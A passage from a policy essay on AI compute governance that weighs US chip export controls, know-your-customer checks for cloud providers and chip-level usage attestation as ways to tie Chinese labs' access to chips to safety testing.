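Johnson connects the November rule with worries about hacking and the design of biological weapons, and the government mentions both cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. But the government is concerned with what hostile states might do with powerful models. The rule's requirements don't depend on whether a lab tests its models, how well its safeguards work, or whether it will publish the weights. An American company that planned to release a dangerous model could use chips in Malaysia under the exemption, while a Chinese lab that kept a similar model's weights secure would need a licence.

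In January 2025 the Commerce Department also put Z.ai on the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to it. The department said it did so because the company's research helped to modernise China's military, an accusation that better safety testing would not have addressed.

Exclusion deterred a merchant's agent from cheating because he could avoid it by being honest. A Chinese lab loses access to chips however careful it is, so the threat of losing them does not deter carelessness. Chips are probably the most valuable thing that anyone outside China can withhold from these labs, and the United States is not using them as leverage for safety.

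Like the American labs' defences against distillation, the controls may still give defenders more time. But the controls could also encourage labs to publish weights, because a lab that can't rent enough chips to serve foreign customers has more reason to give its model away and let the customers supply the chips. It's hard to tell which effect is larger.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Cloud companies could ask customers about safety when they ask about ownership. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed checks like those banks make on their customers. A cloud company would have to verify the identity of any customer using more than a certain amount of computing power, keep records, and report worrying cases to the government, which could order the company to stop the service.

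The Commerce Department proposed something similar in January 2024. The proposal would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any customer among them that trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It had not taken effect a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the reports.

Neither scheme made access depend on safety, but adding such a condition would be a fairly small step. The government already decides case by case whether a data centre may serve Chinese customers. It could grant a licence only if any customer who trains a model above a certain size agrees that, before publishing the weights, it will let outsiders test the model with its safeguards removed. The customer would still hold the weights and could break its promise. But the data centre might then lose its licence,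 so it would have a strong reason to choose its customers carefully. Medieval towns that answered for their merchants' debts had the same incentive. Innocent customers could lose access because of another customer's breach, much as innocent townsmen could be held liable for another merchant's debt.

Privacy is the most obvious objection. Hospitals, law firms and drug companies process confidential data in the cloud and don't want the provider to look at it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could learn much of what they need from information they already have, such as how many chips a customer uses and for how long. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about seven million chip-hours on H100s. At two dollars an hour, that costs $14 million, and a cloud company will notice a bill that large without reading the customer's files. Few customers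 spend that much, and those who do are mostly large companies whose identities the provider already knows.

The 75-minute fine-tuning job would cost $2.50. To catch it, a cloud provider would have to check everyone who rents a single chip for an afternoon and find out what they are training, because the bill doesn't show whether a job removes safeguards. These checks would seriously intrude on students and small businesses, and the fine-tuner could avoid them by using a computer at home.

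Checks on large customers also cost money and can drive business away. A data centre must trace who owns its customers, sometimes through several layers of companies. A lab could also split a training run among clouds that don't share their records. Gomes argues more generally that restrictions push users towards providers that monitor them less, unless governments also offer a supervised alternative. Cheap access to a monitored cloud might keep many users under supervision, though not those who most want to avoid it.

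Gomes proposes building some of the checks into the chips. A secure component could produce signed records of how people use a chip and limit the size of any job that lacks one. Cloud providers would then not have to read customers' data or trust what customers say. This could work for large training runs if most new chips had the component. It would not stop people from removing a model's safeguards unless the limit were low enough to affect a single chip running for an hour, and the millions of older chips would still be exempt. Gomes accepts that old hardware and civil liberties are unsolved problems, and suggests an international body somewhat like the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, so that the checks would not serve one country's interests.

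China's own chips limit what the US can achieve by controlling supply. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly 80 percent of the speed of Nvidia's H100. Huawei makes up for the difference by using more chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis (2025) estimated that a Huawei system with 384 of these chips had about 1.7 times the computing power of a leading Nvidia system with 72 chips, but used about four times as much electricity. China is probably limited more by how many chips it can produce than by their speed, so Chinese labs still have reason to want Nvidia's.

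Chinese developers are also getting used to working without American chips. In January 2026 Z.ai announced that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. A safety condition that applied only to American chips would give Z.ai one more reason to train its next language model on Huawei hardware too, unless Beijing imposed a similar condition on the use of Chinese chips.
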